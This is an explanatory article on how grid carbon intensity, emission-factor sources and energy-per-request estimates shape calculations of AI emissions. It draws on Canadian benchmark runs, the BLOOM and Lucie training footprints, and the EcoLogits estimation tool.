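# How the Carbon Intensity of Electricity Shapes Estimates of AI Emissions

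## How electricity use is turned into a carbon figure

The carbon intensity of electricity, or carbon factor, is the amount of greenhouse gas attributed to one kilowatt-hour (kWh), usually in grams. Estimates of the climate impact of artificial intelligence (AI) depend heavily on it. AI models run on servers in data centres, which emit no CO2 themselves. The CO2 comes from a power plant that may be hundreds of kilometres away and supply thousands of other customers at the same time, so nobody can meter the CO2 from a chatbot's answer. An operator can instead meter the electricity used and multiply it by a carbon factor from a database.

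The carbon figure often depends heavily on the carbon intensity by which electricity use is multiplied. In *Dissecting the Carbon–SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving*, a study of how to spread chatbot requests over several data centres, Topcu, Cim and colleagues (2026) note that carbon intensity varies more than tenfold across regions and over time. Identical servers doing the same work can therefore have very different carbon footprints depending on where they are.

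### The formula

An estimate for AI computing usually has this shape:

emissions = computing energy × PUE × carbon intensity + embodied emissions

Computing energy is the electricity that the servers draw, in kWh, including what idle AI chips and other components use. Topcu and colleagues budgeted a constant 300 watts for each server's processor, memory, networking and other non-AI-chip components, and about 72 watts for each AI chip that has a model loaded but is not processing a request. The chips have a rated limit of 400 watts each, so an estimate based only on busy chips omits a good deal of the electricity.

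Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. It has no unit and cannot fall below 1. At a PUE of 1.2, a data centre uses 0.2 kWh on cooling, lighting and other overhead for every kWh its computing equipment uses.

Carbon intensity is measured in grams per kWh (g/kWh), either of CO2 alone or of CO2-equivalent. CO2-equivalent also includes methane and nitrous oxide, converted by their warming effect, normally over 100 years. Embodied emissions, measured in grams, come from making and transporting the hardware. A task's share of them depends on how much of the hardware's working life it takes up. The data centre's grid does not affect embodied emissions.

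Suppose a job needs 1,000 kWh of computing at a PUE of 1.2, on a grid at 400 g/kWh. Its operational emissions are 480 kg. Better cooling that lowers the PUE to 1.1 would save 40 kg, while moving the job to a grid at 40 g/kWh would save 432 kg. If the grid's emission factor is recorded at twice the true value, the estimate of operational emissions also doubles.

Companies sort these emissions by the categories of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting standard most of them follow. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 covers emissions from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of its value chain. For a company that runs its own data centre, the electricity falls under Scope 2 and the manufacture of the servers under Scope 3. The CO2 from that electricity also counts as Scope 1 for the power company that burned gas to generate it. A business that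 only pays for access to another company's model counts both the electricity and the server manufacturing under Scope 3.

### From power plants to a grid factor

Electricity from many plants mixes on a grid, so a grid's average factor is total emissions over a period divided by the electricity supplied in that period. In practice analysts build it up from the fuels. They multiply each fuel's share of generation by that fuel's own factor and add up the results:

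grid factor = sum over all sources of (share of generation × factor of that source)

The fuel factors come from plant statistics. The International Energy Agency (IEA) multiplies the fuel that a country's plants burned in a year by the fuel's CO2 content, then divides by the electricity produced, according to its *Real-time CO2 Emissions from Electricity Generation Database Documentation*. If a plant sells heat as well as power, the IEA counts only the fuel it allocates to power. Burning natural gas releases roughly 200 g of CO2 per kWh of heat, so a plant that turns half of that heat into electricity has a factor of about 400 g per kWh of electricity.

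Suppose a small grid produces 60 MWh of wind power, counted as zero-carbon, and 40 MWh from gas at 400 g/kWh in one hour. The gas plants emit 16 tonnes (40,000 kWh × 400 g), which averages 160 g/kWh across all 100,000 kWh. If a data centre then switches on one more server, wind output doesn't rise to meet the extra demand. If a gas plant raises its output instead, the next kWh emits 400 g. Both figures are correct for the same grid in the same hour, but 160 g/kWh is an average factor, while 400 g/kWh is a marginal factor, the change in emissions caused by one more or one less unit of demand.

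### Imports and losses

Most grids trade electricity with their neighbours. If the small grid also imports 50 MWh from a coal-heavy neighbour at 700 g/kWh, its customers use 150 MWh, with emissions of 51 tonnes of CO2, and the average rises from 160 to 340 g/kWh. A factor based only on domestic plants would leave out the imported emissions. *Carbon intensity of electricity*, a review of methods and databases by Citterio, Golinucci and colleagues (2026), gives Slovakia and Austria as real examples. Both generate a large share of their electricity from low-carbon sources, but their carbon intensity is higher once the accounts include imports from neighbours such as Poland and the Czech Republic.

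The difficulty is that the neighbour imports too, perhaps from the very grid it exports to. Electricity Maps' *Methodology for the electricity mix and derived signals* (2025), a white paper from a Danish data company, describes the usual way out, flow-tracing. It rests on two assumptions. All power that enters an area, from local plants or over the border, mixes in proportion to its quantity; and once mixed it stays mixed, so exports have the same make-up as local consumption. For each area this gives one balance of carbon in and carbon out:

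factor × (local generation + imports) = local plants' emissions + sum of (each import × the exporter's factor)

Each exporter's emission factor is also unknown and has its own equation, and a computer solves all the equations together. This also handles loops, in which power flows through three countries and back to the first. Electricity Maps estimates that ignoring cross-border flows typically causes an error of 10–15%, and that in some cases the emissions figure is off by a factor of two.

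A smaller correction accounts for electricity lost on the wires. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Frequent Questions About eGRID* puts these losses at about 5% in the United States, so a factor of 160 g per kWh generated becomes about 168 g per kWh delivered.

### Direct and life-cycle factors

The example treated wind as zero-carbon, which is true only of its operation. A direct factor counts what a plant emits while generating, so wind, solar, hydro and nuclear all come out at or near zero. A life-cycle factor adds emissions from extracting and transporting fuel, from building the plant, and sometimes from grid losses. Ember, an energy think tank, uses life-cycle factors. Its *Data Methodology* assigns 24 g/kWh to hydro, 48 to solar and 230 to bioenergy, with coal and gas factors that vary by country.

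For gas, Topcu and colleagues use a median of 490 g/kWh, which Citterio and colleagues identify as a life-cycle value. If the small grid's gas factor is raised from 400 to 490 g/kWh and its 60 MWh of clean electricity is given a wind-like 15 g/kWh, the average rises from 160 to 205 g/kWh, though some of that rise reflects a different assumption about the gas plants themselves. Worldwide, extracting, processing and transporting fuel made up 14% of the power sector's carbon footprint in 2023, according to IEA data reported by the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. The relative gap between direct and life-cycle factors is much wider on a clean grid. A data centre supplied entirely by solar power has a direct factor of zero and a life-cycle factor of 48 g/kWh, so the gap cannot be expressed as a percentage of the direct factor.

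Scope 2 reporting uses direct factors, which cover only emissions at the power plant. Upstream emissions go into Scope 3. An AI estimate that uses Ember's factor, which includes upstream emissions, will therefore differ from a company report that uses the IEA's direct factor, even if both are based on accurate electricity figures.

Sources also differ on how to count the CO2 from burning wood and other biomass. International guidelines leave it out of the energy accounts because regrowing plants are assumed to take it up again, and most sources give a direct factor near zero. Citterio and colleagues found IEA power-plant factors for biomass above 2,000 g/kWh, because that dataset counts the CO2 from the chimney. The IEA's hourly database, however, sets the factor for biofuels to zero.

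### How far sources differ for the same country

Citterio and colleagues compared emission factors from fourteen sources for the 27 EU countries and the United States, using the same technology categories and 100-year warming values for all of them. The direct factors for fossil plants agreed moderately well, with gaps between the lowest and highest source medians of 36% for coal, 52% for oil and 116% for gas. For life-cycle factors, the gaps ranged from 101% to 631%, depending on the technology. Gas is an example of how these gaps arise. Two standard references have a life-cycle median of 490 g/kWh, Electricity Maps clusters around 529, the widely used product database Ecoinvent has 598, and EXIOBASE Hybrid, which tracks transactions through the whole economy, has 780. The EXIOBASE figure includes supply-chain services that the others leave out, as well as part of the steel industry, since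 power plants burn gas from blast furnaces.

Sources differ on the direct emission factor for a single country. For 2023, the gap between the lowest and highest values ranged from 38% of the IEA's value in the country where sources agreed most to 612% where they agreed least. In a worked example for an Italian electricity bill of 10 MWh, the highest emissions estimate is three times the lowest and the difference is 4 tonnes, which implies factors of about 200 and 600 g/kWh.

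These numbers overstate the problem for anyone who has a meter reading. Several of the fourteen sources are economic tables that give emissions per euro or dollar spent. Converting them for the comparison required an electricity price, so any error in the price carries over into the factor. In the 2017 data, the life-cycle range among these monetary sources was on average about 150% larger than among sources in physical units. Citterio and colleagues advise against monetary factors wherever the kWh are known, and an AI estimate starts from kWh. A percentage spread also becomes very large when the reference value is small, as it is for a country with little fossil generation. But the gas figures above still range from 490 to 780, even though none comes from a monetary source. At a minimum, Citterio and colleagues want anyone who publishes a carbon figure to name the factor's source and version,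 which seems reasonable.

### Area, time step, and average or marginal

The time resolution of a carbon intensity figure, the area it covers, and whether it is average or marginal are three largely independent choices. Any combination is possible, and most exist. People often confuse these choices, assuming that an hourly figure must be marginal or that a national figure must be annual.

Carbon intensity is averaged over an area, which can be a country or a grid region where one operator balances supply and demand. The US average for 2024 was 341 g/kWh of CO2-equivalent, according to *Electricity supplied from grid* (2026) by the data vendor Climatiq. Data centres draw on regional grids, so the US average doesn't describe the supply of any particular one. The EPA recommends using its "subregions" to estimate emissions from electricity use, because they follow the physical limits of the network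 and keep exchanges across their borders small. EPA's *Summary Data* (2025) lists the main Alaskan grid at 904 pounds per MWh for 2023, or 410 g/kWh (one pound per MWh is 0.454 g/kWh).

An annual carbon factor averages over nights, seasons and windless weeks, while a time-matched factor covers the hour or shorter interval in which the electricity was used. Topcu and colleagues' formula multiplies the energy used in each interval by that interval's carbon intensity, then adds the results. If a job uses 10 kWh in an hour at 100 g/kWh and 30 kWh in an hour at 300 g/kWh, its emissions total 10 kg, whereas a flat average of 200 g/kWh would give 8 kg. For a load that stays level all year, the two methods give nearly the same result. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's proposed rule has intensified a separate debate over whether companies should have to match their clean-power purchases to their electricity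 use hour by hour.

The choice between an average and a marginal factor depends on the purpose. A company reporting its share of a grid's emissions needs an average factor, and reporting standards call for one. If all customers used the marginal factor in the example, 100 MWh at 400 g/kWh, they would together report 40 tonnes for a grid that emitted 16. A marginal factor suits a decision, such as whether to run a job now or later, because it estimates how the decision would change emissions.

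Average emission factors are calculated from records, but marginal factors require an estimate of what would have happened if electricity use had been different, and the methods are rough. The EPA counts a plant fully as "non-baseload" if it produces 20% or less of what it could, not at all if it produces 80% or more, and partially in between. Climatiq's *Electricity supplied from grid (non-baseload)* (2026) gives the resulting US rate for 2024 as 740 g/kWh, more than double the average of 341 g/kWh. This rate is annual and national, but it is still at least approximately marginal.

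The IEA's method compares each hour with the one before. If total output rises, each fuel whose output rose is weighted by its share of their combined increase. For example, if gas rises by 8 MWh and coal by 4 MWh while reservoir hydro falls by 2 MWh, gas gets two-thirds of the weight and coal one-third. With emission factors of 400 g/kWh for gas and 900 g/kWh for coal, the marginal factor is 567 g/kWh. Both the IEA and the EPA leave out wind and solar, which is usually reasonable because operators cannot increase their output on demand. But this fails during curtailment, when a grid holds back wind or solar output it cannot use or carry, because an extra server might then run on power that would otherwise be wasted.

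The IEA warns that marginal factors may be adequate for small changes but often miss the effects of large ones, and its first example is the siting of new data centres. A large, permanent load can lead someone to build a new power plant. Long-run marginal rates, such as those in *Long-Run Marginal Emission Rates for Electricity* (Gagnon, 2024), a dataset from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, are meant to include that response by modelling how the grid would change. How well any marginal factor accounts for gigawatt-sized loads is disputed, and a study of the PJM grid in the eastern United States addresses the question.

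In company reports, the carbon figure also depends on the accounting method. Location-based accounting uses the average emission factor of the grid where the electricity was used. Market-based accounting uses the emission factor of the electricity the company bought by contract or through energy certificates. Each certificate is a tradable claim to one MWh from a stated source. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, companies should report both figures. The two can differ widely for the same building, which is why Google's figure for a single Gemini prompt drew criticism.

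### Where the factors come from

Five providers supply most of the relevant emission factors. Ember's data are free and cover 215 countries. Its latest annual survey, *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026), has 2025 figures for 91 of them, which account for 93% of the world's electricity. The IEA sells licences for its data. Its *Emissions Factors 2026* (2026) gives direct factors from 1990 to 2024, with provisional 2025 values for the richer OECD countries and some others, plus corrections for grid losses and, in OECD countries, for trade. The IEA's *Emissions Factors Package* adds monthly values for 52 countries, up to March 2026, and a separate IEA database provides upstream factors for life-cycle figures.

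The standard source for the United States is eGRID, the EPA's inventory of nearly every grid-connected power plant. The EPA's newest edition holds 2023 data, and its *Detailed Data* (2025) gave January 2026 as the planned release date for the next. The 2024 numbers above come from an edition published by Cornerstone, a sustainability-data initiative. Cornerstone's *Emission Factors Hub 2026* (2026) also continues a set of tables that the EPA last issued in January 2025. WattTime, an American non-profit, specialises in marginal factors at five-minute intervals, and software that shifts computing to cleaner hours or places often relies on its data.

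| Source | Area | Time step | Kind of factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ember | 215 countries | Year, month | Average, life-cycle |
| IEA, annual factors | Countries worldwide | Year; month for 52 countries | Average, direct; upstream sold separately |
| IEA, real-time data | More than 60 countries | Hour, day | Average and marginal, direct |
| EPA, eGRID | US nation, states, subregions, balancing areas | Year | Average and non-baseload, direct |
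| Electricity Maps | Grid zones and countries worldwide | Hour | Average with imports traced, direct or life-cycle |
| WattTime | Grid regions | Five minutes | Marginal |

Some hourly figures are modelled rather than measured. Electricity Maps grades its zones by the data available for each. Germany, France and Great Britain have hourly records of the full power mix. For China, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, as of January 2025, the company had only monthly or yearly totals and used a model to estimate the hourly values. The IEA's hourly list does not include China. The IEA also considers its real-time factors poorly suited to company reporting, because the grid operators' feeds leave out some rooftop panels, other small generators and factories that make their own power.

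## The same task run on two grids

A computer that uses more energy can have a smaller carbon footprint than a more efficient one if its electricity is clean enough. In *Evaluating the Environmental Impact of using SLMs and Prompt Engineering*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) ran the same programming problems through the same AI models on two ordinary research computers, one in Alberta and one in Ontario. The Ontario machine used 113.54% more energy per problem, but its estimated emissions were 78% lower.

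### Two machines in Canada

The study mainly examined how the wording of a prompt affects a model's accuracy and energy use. Al Mamun and Uddin tested 11 open models with 1 to 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), small enough for developers to run on their own hardware. The models wrote code for 164 problems from HumanEval+ and 150 from MBPP+, two public collections of programming exercises with automatic tests. The study compared six prompting strategies. The simplest just states the problem, while self-consistency, which used the most energy on average, has the model solve it five times and takes the most common answer.

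The researchers compared the two machines on the MBPP+ problems using chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model reason step by step before it answers. They had already dropped the three smallest models because two often failed to return usable code and the third produced far more text than the rest.

The Alberta machine had an Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 250 watts. The Ontario machine had an Nvidia L40S, rated at 350 watts, and more powerful conventional processors. CodeCarbon, an open-source tool, tracked the power drawn by the processors, AI chip and memory during each run and multiplied the energy used by a stored carbon factor for the province. The estimate excludes cooling and the manufacture of the machines.

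| Average per problem | Alberta | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first attempt | 58.66% | 58.25% |
| Tokens (word fragments read and written) | 561 | 601 |
| Energy | 0.297 Wh | 0.634 Wh |
| Carbon factor | 627 g/kWh | 65 g/kWh |
| Emissions | 0.186 g | 0.041 g |

The two machines did nearly the same work equally well, so the emissions gap must come from differences in energy use and carbon intensity. Ontario's emissions were 0.22 times Alberta's, and its energy use was 2.135 times Alberta's. The carbon intensity of Ontario's grid must then be about a tenth of Alberta's (0.22 ÷ 2.135 ≈ 0.10). CodeCarbon's emission factors for the two grids give the same ratio (65 ÷ 627 ≈ 0.10).

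The figures had to agree because CodeCarbon calculated the emissions from those two factors, so the check only confirms the arithmetic. The energy readings are the actual measurements, and they show that one fairly ordinary server can use twice as much energy as another on the same job.

Al Mamun and Uddin also calculated that the Ontario machine would emit about 0.4 g per problem on Alberta's electricity, more than twice as much as the Alberta machine emits there. By the same arithmetic, the Alberta machine would emit only 0.019 g in Ontario. The more efficient Alberta machine therefore cuts emissions by about half on either grid, but this saves about 0.21 g per problem in Alberta and only 0.02 g in Ontario, where emissions are already much lower.

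With results from both machines pooled, the correlation between energy and CO2 was only 0.31 on one problem set and 0.33 on the other. On a single machine it would be a perfect 1, because CodeCarbon multiplies every energy reading by the same constant.

### How firm the 78% is

The 78% figure depends on an outdated carbon intensity factor for Alberta. CodeCarbon uses historical averages, and Alberta's grid has been getting cleaner quickly. Al Mamun and Uddin estimate that using live 2026 data would lower the Alberta emissions estimate by about 31%, which implies a factor of roughly 432 g/kWh. If Ontario's factor stayed at 65 g/kWh, the Ontario machine's emissions would be 68% lower than the Alberta machine's, and Alberta's grid would emit between six and seven times as much carbon per kWh as Ontario's.

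The researchers argue that old factors change only the absolute figures and leave their comparisons of models and prompts intact. This is true for runs on one machine, because the same factor applies to each run and cancels out. Comparisons between provinces use different factors, so correcting Alberta's directly changes the headline result.

CodeCarbon's fuel factors may be part of the problem. The tool assigns 743 g/kWh to natural gas, which supplies much of Alberta's power. That is about 50% higher than the standard life-cycle median of 490 g/kWh.

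The choice of area matters even more. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) lists a Canadian average of 192 g/kWh, which is about three times CodeCarbon's factor for Ontario and a third of its factor for Alberta. An analyst who applied that average to the same energy readings would get 0.057 g per problem for the Alberta machine and 0.122 g for the Ontario machine, and would wrongly conclude that the Ontario machine was dirtier.

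### How far grids differ

The range between countries is wider than the tenfold gap between the two provinces. *Context Is Not Free* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to route chatbot conversations between data centres, compared Ember's 2024 average carbon intensities for 21 countries and areas. They ranged from 35 g/kWh in Switzerland to 705 g/kWh in India, a difference of about twentyfold. A request that uses 1 Wh would emit 0.035 g in Switzerland and 0.705 g in India.

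Carbon intensity also varies widely within large countries. It differs more than fivefold between US subregions, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed accounting framework for companies.

Annual averages also hide large swings over time. Zhang and colleagues used Electricity Maps' five-minute data for 2025 for Austria, Great Britain, Belgium and California. Within each region, the highest carbon intensity was 2.7 to 5.9 times the lowest. The median gap between regions at the same moment was 2.25-fold, and each of the four was the cleanest between 13% and 32% of the time. On these four grids, when a task runs can therefore matter as much as where it runs. Timing matters less than location in the comparison between Switzerland and India, because no plausible daily swing would close a twentyfold gap.

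### Which input moves the result most

An emissions estimate is the product of its inputs, so the most uncertainty comes from the input with the largest ratio between its highest and lowest plausible values.

Suppose an analyst knows that a large chatbot answered an ordinary question but has no idea where. Carbon intensity could be anywhere from 35 to 705 g/kWh, a ratio of 20. Energy might plausibly run from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh, a ratio of 3.8, and PUE from 1.05 to 1.40, a ratio of 1.3. Multiplied together, the three ratios put the highest estimate at about 100 times the lowest. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which makes it possible to give each input a share:

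ln 100 ≈ ln 20 + ln 3.8 + ln 1.3

4.6 ≈ 3.0 + 1.3 + 0.3

Carbon intensity accounts for about 65% of the total uncertainty, energy use for just under 30% and PUE for about 6%. If the analyst then learns that the data centre is in Switzerland, most of the uncertainty about carbon intensity disappears and energy use becomes the largest unknown. The largest source of uncertainty therefore depends on what the analyst already knows.

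### How uncertain energy per request is

The energy figures in that example come from a Microsoft study, *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025). Its main finding is that estimates from outside production settings overstate the energy of a request by 4 to 20 times. Commercial services use batching, which means that one server handles many users' requests together and its power is shared among them. A benchmark that sends one request at a time attributes all of the server's power to that request.

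Oviedo and colleagues divided the power that a busy server draws by the number of tokens it produces per second to get the energy per token, then multiplied this by the length of the answer and by PUE. They repeated the calculation for 10,000 random combinations of answer length, power and PUE. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh per request, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

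They then compared earlier figures with their own estimates for the same models, after adjusting for the number format that the chips used:

- For Llama 3.1 70B, the AI Energy Score benchmark implies 1.01 Wh, against an estimate of 0.09 Wh (11 times as much).
- For Mixtral 8x22B, an IEA figure implies about 1.25 Wh, against 0.06 Wh (21 times).
- For DeepSeek-R1, another IEA figure implies about 2.25 Wh, against 0.63 Wh (just under 4 times).

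Oviedo and colleagues all work for Microsoft, which has an interest in low estimates, and they assume busy servers. A half-empty server uses more energy per token, which matters when software moves requests between data centres. Still, independent measurements mostly support their estimates. For Llama 3.1 405B, the ML.ENERGY benchmark measured 0.21 Wh per request, well below their estimate of 0.39 Wh. Some of the difference arises because most published measurements count only the AI chips.

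At its upper end, the energy error is as large as the whole range in carbon intensity between Switzerland and India, but it consistently overstates energy use. An analyst who knows that a figure comes from an unbatched benchmark can therefore look for a better one, or at least scale it down. This kind of correction isn't possible when a provider hasn't disclosed its sites, because the true carbon intensity could be far above or below the analyst's guess.

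The Alberta machine used 0.297 Wh per problem with models of at most 34 billion parameters, almost as much as the 0.31 Wh median for production models at least six times larger. The tasks differ, but a likely reason for the similar energy use is that a research computer's power isn't shared among many users at once.

### Differences between tasks

The type of task also affects how much energy a request actually uses. Oviedo and colleagues estimated a median of 3.91 Wh for long reasoning requests, about 13 times the median for ordinary requests. In a separate simulation, Garland and Heneghan found a mean of 0.261 Wh for general chat and 5.464 Wh for deep problem solving.

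A few heavy requests can therefore use most of the electricity. In the simulation, the top 10% of requests used 58% of it. The mean was 0.797 Wh per task, while the median was 0.297 Wh. Multiplying a published median by the number of requests gives a total that is far too low, because totals depend on the mean.

| Input | What is unknown | Plausible range | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon intensity | Country | 35–705 g/kWh | 20 | Zhang and colleagues |
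| Carbon intensity | US subregion | | More than 5 | *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* |
| Carbon intensity | Time, in a known region | | 2.7–5.9 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Energy per request | Type of task (means) | 0.26–5.46 Wh | 21 | Garland and Heneghan |
| Energy per request | Whether a benchmark reflects production | | 4–20 | Oviedo and colleagues |
| Energy per request | Details of an ordinary request (middle half) | 0.16–0.60 Wh | 3.8 | Oviedo and colleagues |
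| PUE | Data centre | 1.05–1.40 | 1.3 | Oviedo and colleagues |

The ranges are not strictly comparable. For example, the range for an ordinary request leaves out half the simulated results, while the country range runs from the lowest value to the highest. They are still good enough to show that PUE rarely matters much and that either carbon intensity or energy can matter most.

Garland and Heneghan applied their model to a university with 20,000 students. They estimated that its AI use would take 17.3 MWh in 2026, with a 15-fold range from 3.1 to 47.1 MWh. For the carbon factor they tried several kinds of supply, from a low-carbon mix at 25 g/kWh to an even mix of coal and gas at 751 g/kWh, a 30-fold range. At 17.3 MWh, annual emissions would be 0.4 tonnes with the low-carbon mix and 13 tonnes with coal and gas. By the ratio test, carbon intensity affects the estimate more than energy use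 does, because its range is wider.

But few universities know that little about their supplier. Among the actual countries in the study's table, carbon intensity varies 16-fold, from 41 g/kWh in France to 671 in India, which is about the same as the energy range. If the university knew that its provider used only data centres in Germany and the United States, the factors would be 334 and 384, which are 15% apart. Almost all the remaining uncertainty would then be about energy, at least with national averages.

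The Canadian results also fit this pattern. Al Mamun and Uddin call grid carbon intensity the dominant factor in emissions, and it is clearly the dominant factor in the gap between their two machines. But with direct prompts, emissions per problem ranged from about 0.03 to 0.76 g across the 11 models, a 25-fold difference that is larger than the gap between the two grids. Some of that range may come from tiny models that barely worked, but Gemma3 27B still emitted about four times as much as Qwen3-Coder 30B, a slightly larger and more accurate model.

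Prompting can also cancel the advantage of a clean grid. Averaged over both problem sets, self-consistency in Ontario emitted 0.261 g per problem, more than the 0.212 g of a direct prompt in Alberta. The more elaborate prompt and Ontario's less efficient machine together offset the grid's tenfold advantage. The share of correct answers was about two percentage points higher with self-consistency.

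### When moving a task uses more energy

So far the task has been the same in both places. Moving a chatbot conversation partway through can change the task, because the server that handled the earlier turns keeps intermediate results in a cache. A server elsewhere has to process the whole conversation again. Zhang and colleagues show that the move reduces emissions only if

carbon intensity of new region ÷ carbon intensity of old region < energy with the cache ÷ energy without it

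With 4,000 tokens of earlier conversation, they calculate that the new region must be 68% cleaner, because answering without the cache takes about three times the energy. At the median gap between their four regions, 2.25-fold, the cleaner region is only 56% cleaner, so moving there would raise emissions. The 68% threshold is rough because it covers a single turn and rests on assumed energy ratios. A new conversation has no history to reprocess, so it can start in the cleanest region without this penalty.

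### The early training studies

Researchers first noticed the effect of location when they estimated the emissions from training models. In *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (2019), Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues presented an online calculator and found that the choice of data centre alone could change a training run's direct emissions 40-fold. They also noted that if most users moved to low-carbon sites, those sites would fill up and other servers would have to do the remaining work, so the overall saving would be much smaller.

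In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) reported that emissions differed about 5 to 10-fold between locations, even within the same country and company. They mostly studied Google, and the figure reflects its purchases of clean power as well as the local grids. In *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances*, Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues (2022) studied Microsoft's cloud, using marginal emissions factors instead of averages. They found that choosing the right region could reduce operational emissions more than the other methods they tried, though the time of day also mattered. They counted only the electricity used by the AI chips, which in one test was 74% of the total for the components measured.

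The clearest early parallel to the Canadian result is BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that was trained in France. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) puts the emissions from the electricity used in its final training at 24.7 tonnes. *LLaMA* (2023), a paper on a family of Meta models, compares BLOOM with OPT, an earlier Meta model. Using its own energy formula, it estimates that BLOOM emitted 27 tonnes on a grid at 57 g/kWh and OPT emitted 82 tonnes on a grid at 231 g/kWh. Dividing each total by the grid's carbon intensity gives about 474 MWh for BLOOM and 355 MWh for OPT, so BLOOM emitted about a third as much as OPT despite using about a third more electricity.

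To compare the models themselves, Meta's researchers then applied the US average of 385 g/kWh to both. This gives about 182 tonnes for BLOOM and 137 for OPT, so BLOOM's figure is now the higher one. Both comparisons are correct, but the first shows what the two training runs emitted and the second shows which model needed more electricity.

A wrong assumption about where a model was trained can distort an estimate of its emissions. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) covers many models and infers missing details. It estimates 220 tonnes for BLOOM, against published figures of 50 to 80, and attributes the gap to its assumptions about training location and electricity mix.

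### Hardware emissions on a clean grid

Luccioni and colleagues found that BLOOM's footprint roughly doubled, to 50.5 tonnes, when they included equipment manufacturing and the rest of the energy use. A newer study of Jean Zay, the French supercomputer where BLOOM was trained, can be used to calculate how much manufacturing limits the gain from a clean grid.

*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) examines the section of Jean Zay that trained Lucie, a French-led open model with 7 billion parameters. The section has 1,456 Nvidia H100 chips and uses 10,299 MWh a year, including cooling. At the French factor of 21.7 g/kWh, that electricity accounts for 223.5 tonnes of emissions a year, or 54% of the total. The other 194.2 tonnes come mostly from manufacturing the equipment, spread over its lifetime, and include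 18 tonnes from leaking refrigerant and backup diesel. Lucie's share of the total was 21.1 tonnes.

If the same machines ran on the US average of 341 g/kWh, their electricity would account for about 3,512 tonnes a year, and the other 194 tonnes would be only 5% of the total. By these factors, the carbon intensity of US electricity is almost 16 times that of French electricity, but the total footprint would be only about 9 times as large, because the 194 tonnes would not change. Even with zero-emission electricity, 46% of the present French total would remain.

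The two parts are equal when the carbon factor is 194.2 tonnes ÷ 10,299 MWh, or about 19 g/kWh. Below that level, longer hardware lifetimes and cleaner manufacturing can cut emissions more than cleaner power can. France is already close, with a 2025 factor of 19.6 g/kWh according to Léobet and colleagues.

This threshold is approximate. The manufacturing figure for the H100 comes from Nvidia and covers only part of the production chain. If the French electricity had the life-cycle factor of 41 g/kWh that Garland and Heneghan list, the share from hardware and leaks would fall from 46% to about 31%. The threshold also depends on the assumed equipment lifetimes. Léobet and colleagues spread the emissions from manufacturing the computing equipment over ten years, six of intensive use and four of lighter use. If the equipment lasted only five years, the non-electricity share would rise to about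 55%.

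## Hosted models whose location is undisclosed: EcoLogits and the How Hungry Is AI benchmark

Most people use AI models that run on a provider's servers, and providers rarely disclose how much electricity an answer used or where the server is. An outsider who wants a carbon figure therefore has to estimate the energy and guess which grid supplied it. EcoLogits, a software package, and How Hungry Is AI, a benchmark study, both estimate the energy but use different assumptions about the grid.

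### One request through EcoLogits

EcoLogits is a free Python package that estimates the footprint of each request a program sends to a hosted model. CodeCarbon, the tool behind the Canadian comparison, can't do this because it tracks the machine it runs on. *EcoLogits* (Rincé and Banse, 2025) describes a bottom-up method that estimates the impact of each component of the service, adds the results together and assigns a share to the request. The package supports OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face, according to Ecosyste.ms' *EcoLogits*, a catalogue entry that repeats the project's own description.

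That description includes a short program that requests a joke from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The request goes to OpenAI as usual, and when the joke comes back, EcoLogits has the model's name, the number of tokens in the answer and the time it took. It also needs the model's size, which OpenAI doesn't publish. Rincé and Banse say they have to make "educated guesses" about the size of such models and the hardware that runs them.

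A model's total number of parameters affects how many AI chips are needed to hold it, and the number of active parameters, those used for each token, affects how much computing each token needs. OpenGateLLM's *Environmental footprint* documents a French government gateway to AI models that relies on EcoLogits. Its sample configuration for GPT-4o mini has 35 billion parameters, all active.

EcoLogits estimates the electricity used, including data-centre overhead such as cooling, from the model's size, the token count and the response time. OpenGateLLM does not list prompt length among the inputs. A request to summarise a long report in one line therefore gets about the same estimate as a short question with a one-line answer, unless the summary takes noticeably longer.

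EcoLogits then multiplies the electricity by the carbon factor of a zone, such as a country, and adds a share of the emissions from making and transporting the hardware. Rincé and Banse leave out training, data transfer, the user's own device and the disposal of old equipment.

### The zone that EcoLogits assumes

The choice of zone can change the result severalfold. In April 2025, the online calculator of GenAI Impact, the non-profit that developed EcoLogits, showed an example with 4.39 Wh of electricity and 2.68 g of emissions, or about 610 g/kWh including hardware. If the Jean Zay supercomputer ran on electricity at the US average of 341 g/kWh, hardware and leaks would make up only about 5% of its total emissions. The calculator's example therefore probably used a grid much dirtier than the US average.

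GenAI Impact's *Supplemental material*, a public spreadsheet, lists the current assumptions about data centres and the estimated designs of undisclosed models. GenAI Impact updates the spreadsheet with new releases of EcoLogits and warns that the data might be inaccurate. RESET's *Ecologits Estimates Resource Consumption of Language Models* notes that the calculator also repeatedly mentions the inaccuracy of its results. Because the assumptions change, anyone who publishes an EcoLogits figure should give the software version and the zone. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a lower figure next year comes from a cleaner data centre or a new entry in the spreadsheet.

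Users can override the zone by choosing a country in the calculator's expert mode. In OpenGateLLM, the operator sets a zone for each model and provider in a configuration file, and the sample entry for GPT-4o mini uses "WOR", the code for the world average. Neither setting changes where the model runs. In a public discussion, the EcoLogits developers told a user that choosing France applies the French electricity mix, so the result is only right if the data centre is in France.

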